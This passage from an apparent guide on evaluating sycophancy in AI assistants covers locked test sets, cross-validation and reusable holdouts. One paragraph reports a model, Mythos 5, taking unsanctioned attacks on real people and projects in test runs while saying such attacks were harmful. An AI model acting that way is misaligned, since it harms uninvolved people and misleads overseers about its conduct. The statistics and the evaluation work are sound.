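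The team can test whether a prompt works on new topics by leaving one topic out while writing it. If nobody looks at health conversations until the prompt is finished, they provide a fair test of whether the assistant has also stopped flattering people about things other than essays. Even 20 conversations can reveal a large gap. If 10 of them are sycophantic, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 30% to 70%, far above the 2% in the logs as a whole. If the team then adds a rule about medicine, it needs a different topic for the next test.

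**Other labellers** can show whether the prompt has improved the assistant or only adapted it to the original annotators' taste. If those annotators dislike gushing language and tend to mark it as flattery, a prompt that makes the assistant less effusive will score well with them on any number of new conversations, even if the assistant still gives false reassurance. Nurses labelling the health conversations from the written rules would be more likely to notice that reassurance. A judge model is a poor substitute unless the team has checked it on health conversations too.

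**Longer interactions** give the assistant more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being flattering, about a third of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). The risk may also grow if a user keeps insisting on a false belief. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the original 43 runs, or 21%. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed one transcript from a particular point, the model began the attack in 83% of runs. The two figures count different things, but they suggest that earlier events in a task can strongly affect what a model does next.

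Long tasks can also reveal a gap between a model's answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues edited 16 places in a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work to indicate that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a golden set containing only questions about whether such an attack was acceptable.

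**Real use** is the most direct test of how the assistant treats its users. The team can give the new prompt to a random half of users and keep the old one for the rest, then have annotators label conversations from both halves without knowing which prompt was used. Random assignment prevents a change in what people ask about from being mistaken for an effect of the prompt. The team should oversample health conversations and reweight the results. This test covers only the people who use the assistant now, so it can't show how the prompt would perform in a clinic. It also exposes users to any failures that the earlier tests missed, so it is a bad way to first discover dangerous behaviour.

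## Which procedures keep results from a small set reliable?

A locked test set is a group of labelled items that a team scores only for its final report and never uses to make choices. Suppose a team has labelled 200 randomly drawn conversations and wants to pick the best of 20 judge prompts, then report how well that prompt agrees with the annotators. (The same approach works for system prompts, except that each version's replies need new labels.) The team has to decide how many of the 200 conversations to put in the locked test set.

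Suppose the prompts' true agreement rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their sampling errors are independent. The earlier formulas for selection bias then give these results:

| Use of the 200 labels | True lead of the chosen prompt over the average one | Overstatement of its agreement | 95% margin for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune and report on all 200 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 4 points, around an inflated score |
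| 150 for tuning, 50 locked | 4.3 | None | 8 points |
| 100 for tuning, 100 locked | 4.0 | None | 6 points |
| 50 for tuning, 150 locked | 3.2 | None | 5 points |

Compared with tuning on everything, the even split lowers judge quality by 0.6 points and widens the margin from 4 points to 6, but it removes the bias, as Hu and Tang's 64 fresh items did. The split seems worthwhile for any score the team plans to publish. If the team only wants a better judge and won't quote a score, it can tune on all 200.

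The team should split the conversations at random before anyone studies them for ideas, and score only one prompt on the locked part. If the team edits the prompt because of a disappointing score, the 100 locked items become tuning data, and the next score needs new ones. Deciding beforehand what level of agreement is good enough for the planned use helps the team know when to stop tuning.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends splitting the labelled data into three parts. Researchers use the first part, 10–20% of the data, to study errors and rewrite prompts freely. They then fix a list of candidates, compare them on another 40–60%, and score the best one once on the remaining 20–30%.

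Their example shows why errors should be read on a separate part of the labelled set. A judge rated how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2, and scored 7 of 10 conversations one point too high. Its explanations showed that it also gave credit for goals that were measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.22 to 0.89. The diagnosis is convincing, but an alpha reached by revising the prompt to fix known errors can't be used to predict agreement on new conversations.

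The middle part guards against choosing a prompt that wins only because someone wrote its rules to fix errors they had already read. With 200 labels, though, the largest test set the guide recommends has only 60 items, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A team that has to publish its result might prefer to use 30 conversations for reading, 70 for comparing prompts and 100 for the final test.

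### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every item contribute to both tuning and testing. With 200 conversations, it could work like this:

1. Divide the conversations at random into five groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside and run the whole tuning procedure on the other 160, including any further splits it uses to choose between prompts.
3. Score the chosen prompt on the 40 conversations set aside.
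4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other groups, starting from scratch each time.
5. Average the five scores.
6. Run the procedure once more on all 200 conversations and use the prompt it produces.

Because all 200 conversations serve as test items, the margin is again about 4 points. The true margin is slightly wider, since the five runs share much of their tuning data. The average describes the tuning procedure, because the five scores may belong to five different prompts, and the prompt from step 6 has no score on unseen items. In the running example, tuning on 160 conversations finds a prompt 4.4 points better than average, while tuning on all 200 finds one 4.6 points better, so the estimate is slightly too low for a typical final prompt. An unlucky final run could still produce a worse prompt.

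Step 4 rules out most manual tuning, because a developer who has read the failures in one group can't forget them when that group is used for testing. The method therefore suits automatic optimisers and fixed lists of prompts. For a list of 20 judge prompts it takes very little work, because the team can run each prompt once on all 200 conversations, store the 4,000 verdicts and calculate the rest from them.

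Fang and colleagues expect nested cross-validation to help less here than in ordinary machine learning, where training on different data produces different models. A given prompt returns the same verdict on a conversation whichever group the conversation is in, provided the judge's output isn't random. But nested cross-validation still removes selection bias, because that bias comes from choosing the prompt, and the procedure may choose a different one each time.

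Zhang and colleagues propose a related method called SIREN, which starts after tuning ends. It freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. In each split, one part sets the weight of each prompt, and the other supplies the scores for a weighted average. SIREN then averages over the splits and computes an interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

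The default weights are nearly even because they are proportional to e raised to the power of the score. A prompt that scores 95% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 85%. The result is close to the average for the whole shortlist, which could be well below the performance of the prompt the team actually uses. A setting that gives more weight to the highest-scoring prompts reduces this gap. The guarantees for SIREN's intervals also hold only for large samples, so they offer little assurance with 200 items.

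### Related items and worked examples

A random split doesn't separate tuning from testing if the items include several versions of the same scenario. Suppose the 200 items are 40 scenarios with five versions each. If the team splits the items at random into two halves, about 38 of the scenarios will have versions in both. A rule that somebody writes after reading one version of a scenario will then score well on the other versions in the test set.

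The team should assign whole scenarios at random, 20 to each part, rather than divide a scenario's items between the parts. Conversations from one user, or excerpts from one long transcript, should also be kept together. As in the earlier example, the 100 locked items may then give only as much precision as about 38 independent ones, but splitting up the scenarios would only hide this loss of precision.

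Many judge prompts contain few-shot examples, which are labelled conversations that show the model how to apply the rule. If 10 of these come from the 100 test conversations, the prompt contains a tenth of the answers. A judge that is right 90% of the time on other conversations would then score about 91% on the test set. This error is small, but it would be larger if other test conversations closely resembled the examples.

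Examples shown to the judge count as tuning data even if the team removes them from the test set, because they influence every verdict and the team will usually keep the ones that raise the score. The team should therefore take them from the tuning part and leave them out when it calculates agreement there. In nested cross-validation, each run has to draw its examples from its own 160 conversations.

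### Asking the locked set more than once

A team that revises its judge every month can't collect 100 new labels each time. Several methods let the team reuse a hidden set by limiting how much the set reveals.

**The Ladder**, by Blum and Hardt, publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, only when a submission beats the best published score by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations.

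The method did well on large sets. In Blum and Hardt's simulated contest with 4,000 hidden labels, it largely withstood a version of the majority-vote attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the ranking barely changed. But the guarantee is very weak for small sets. With 20 submissions and 100 items, the tightest error bound that the theorem can guarantee with 95% probability is about 68 points. With 10,000 items, the bound is still 14 points.

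A practical version sets the step automatically to one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the previous best. In the earlier comparison of two system prompts, the new one fixed 8 replies and spoiled 4, a gain of 4 points. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the Ladder would publish the gain, although it could easily be due to chance. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that their step corresponds to a lenient significance level of about 0.15 and doesn't correct for repeated tests.

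Colleagues who share what they learn need to use a single Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

**The reusable holdout**, by Dwork and colleagues, uses a tuning set that the team can see and a hidden set that it can't. For each new prompt, an algorithm called Thresholdout does the following:

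1. It scores the prompt on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it reports the tuning score. This tells the team almost nothing about the hidden items.
3. If they differ by more, the prompt has probably overfitted. The algorithm then reports the hidden score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of disclosures.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

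The noise has to hide the effect of any single hidden item. A little noise is enough with 10,000 items, because each one changes the score by only 0.01 percentage points. With 100 items, each one changes the score by a whole point, and noise large enough to hide that would also hide most real improvements. To guarantee answers within 10 points for 20 adaptively chosen prompts, with a budget of one disclosure, the theorem requires about 1.1 million items. Hoeffding's inequality requires 334 if the 20 prompts are fixed in advance. The theorem's constants are conservative, so a smaller set might work in practice, but the team would have no proof that it did.

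Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Is the hidden score more than 10 points below the tuning score?" It stops after a fixed number of alarms, or "yes" answers. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for any prompt fixed in advance. If the method stops after its first alarm, that chance is at most 2.1% for the twentieth prompt, even if the team wrote the prompt in response to earlier answers. The method can work with a small set, but only to detect large drops.

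**REUSE**, from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), develops the idea of revealing only decisions for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the developer, human or AI, proposes one or more changes and learns only whether REUSE accepted one of them. REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on the hidden items and runs a one-sided sign test on the items where the two differ. It is designed so that, with 95% probability, every change it accepts over the entire process is a real improvement.

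Because the developer sees only decisions, the hidden items can affect later proposals only through the sequence of acceptances and rejections. REUSE therefore divides its 5% error allowance among all possible sequences. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

allowance = 0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways that p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. By default, half the allowance goes to the sign test. The other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the improvement, which the developer doesn't see during the search.

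Suppose the sycophancy team tests one judge prompt per round on 100 hidden conversations. In the first round, REUSE accepts the new prompt only if the p-value is at most 0.00625. If the prompt changes 12 verdicts, at least 11 of the changes have to be improvements. After three rejections, the limit in the fourth round is 0.000625. If the current prompt agrees with the annotators on 90 conversations, even a perfect new prompt could correct only ten verdicts. Its p-value would be 0.00098, so REUSE would reject it.

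With 200 hidden conversations and 20 errors, a prompt that fixed every error and introduced none could still pass after more than 100 rejections. But a more realistic change that fixes 12 errors and introduces 4 has a p-value of 0.04, which is too high to pass even in the first round.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on much larger sets, of 2,000 and 10,000 items. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts types of forest. With 2,000 items, a simple rule that took the highest-scoring improvement accepted 390 changes over 30 runs. When checked on 50,000 held-out examples, 75 of those changes brought no improvement, while all 97 changes that REUSE accepted did. The final programs were still about equally good, with average gains of 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE. The simple rule's mistakes did little lasting harm, so the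 main benefit of REUSE was that each change it accepted could be trusted.

REUSE also used 20,000 development examples to screen changes before testing them on the hidden set. In follow-up runs with 2,000 hidden items, it used the hidden set only about four times in 200 rounds. A variant that used the hidden set in every round accepted one change per run, while the standard version accepted about three. A team with 200 labels has no comparable development set.

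For a small team, the best lesson from these methods is to use the locked set rarely and reveal only whether each prompt is accepted or rejected. Suppose the team plans three checks, and each decision can affect which prompt it tests next. It could test one possible prompt in the first round, either of two in the second and any of four in the third, which makes seven possible prompts. Allowing for seven comparisons widens the margin of error for a 90% score on 100 items from 6 points to about 8. Ten checks would mean allowing for 1,023 possible prompts, with a margin of about 12 points. The team can look at the actual scores after the last check.

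### Reporting a winner's score without fresh items

Sometimes a team has already scored every candidate on all its items and has no labels left. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a way to compute a valid interval for the winner's true score, which they call the zoom correction. The simplest version finds the lower end as follows:

1. Calculate the margin that would make the intervals for all the candidates correct at once with 95% probability. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them.
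2. Find the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by no more than four margins, subtract the current margin from the winner's score and stop.
3. Otherwise, drop that candidate, deduct a small part of the error allowance, recalculate the margin for those that remain and return to step 2.

For the upper end, the cut-off in step 2 is two margins instead of four, so the upper margin can be narrower. This makes sense because a winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low.

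With 20 prompts, 100 items and scores near 90%, the Bonferroni margin is about 9 points, compared with 6 for a prompt chosen in advance. The zoom correction drops a prompt only if it trails the leader by more than 36 points, which will hardly ever happen among sensible judge prompts, so it will usually give the same lower end of the interval as Bonferroni. It helps more on public leaderboards with many weak entries. On Chatbot Arena, Zrnic and Fithian used it to narrow the models that might truly have the highest win rate to six, compared with nine using Bonferroni.

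If the team tunes on all 200 conversations and then applies the correction, the margin is 6.4 points, almost the same as with 100 locked items, and the prompt is slightly better. The correction is therefore a reasonable alternative to a split when the team has a fixed list of prompts. The winning score is still inflated, so the team should quote the interval. If the team wrote later prompts in response to earlier scores or errors, the correction doesn't apply, but a locked test set still works.

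The bell curve is unreliable for scores near 100%. For those scores, the team can base the correction on exact binomial probabilities instead, because the correction works with any valid bound on the error.

### More items or a second annotator?

Suppose the team has 100 conversations labelled by one annotator and can collect another 100 labels. If it labels 100 new conversations, the standard error of the sycophancy rate falls from 3.0 points to 2.1. If a second annotator labels the original 100 and the team averages the two sets of labels, the standard error falls only to about 2.6 (given the kappa of 0.56 in the earlier example). Labelling new conversations therefore improves precision more.

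But collecting more labels from the same person won't show whether that person applies the rule strangely. A compromise is to have the first annotator label new conversations and a second annotator check a selection. If the first annotator has marked 20 of 200 conversations as sycophantic, the second could label all 20 and a random 40 of the other 180, mixed together and without seeing the first labels. The second annotator then labels 60 conversations instead of 200, and each of the random 40 counts as 4.5 conversations in the agreement table.

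If nobody has tested the labelling rule yet, the team should first add a second annotator, because a precise estimate based on a vague rule is of little use. If the team plans to use the judge's labels for counting, it should also reserve some hand labels for a random sample of the new data, at least the 30 per condition that Arawjo recommends.

### When to replace a set

A team should replace its locked set once someone has edited a prompt in response to its items. It should also replace the set if users have started asking about different things, if the items may have entered a model's training data, or if almost every prompt now scores close to 100%. The old items are still useful for tuning. If only the labelling rule has changed, relabelling may be enough.

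Scores from different sets aren't directly comparable. Suppose last year's system prompt scored 94% on the old set and this year's scores 90% on the new one. The team then runs last year's prompt on the new messages and has annotators label the replies. Last year's prompt scores 88%, 2 points below this year's, so the apparent decline came from the change of set.

The team should compare both prompts on both sets rather than subtract 6 points from every old score to convert it to the new scale. The 6-point difference between the sets has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the adjustment might not be the same for other prompts. The new annotators should also relabel some of the old replies, without knowing which ones are old, to show whether they are stricter than the old annotators. The team should do all this while it can still run the old version, because, as Fang and colleagues warn,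 providers may withdraw older models or change them without notice.

### What to report

A log kept during tuning makes the final report easy to write. Fang and colleagues suggest recording the date, the prompt version and the agreement statistics for each round, and keeping the original version of any label that somebody later corrects. For the team's judge, a complete report could be as short as this:

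- **Sampling:** 200 conversations drawn at random from one month's logs, split at random by user into 100 for tuning and 100 for testing.
- **Schema:** the full labelling rule with its version number, including how annotators treated unclear cases.
- **Annotators:** who they were, what they could see, and the four-number table of their agreement before any discussion.
- **Prompts tried:** 20 on the tuning set and one on the test set, with the judge model's version and settings.
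- **Items that influenced the prompt:** the 100 tuning conversations, six of which appear in it as examples, and none of the test conversations.
- **Result:** agreement on 90 of the 100 test conversations, with a 95% Wilson interval from 82.6% to 94.5%.
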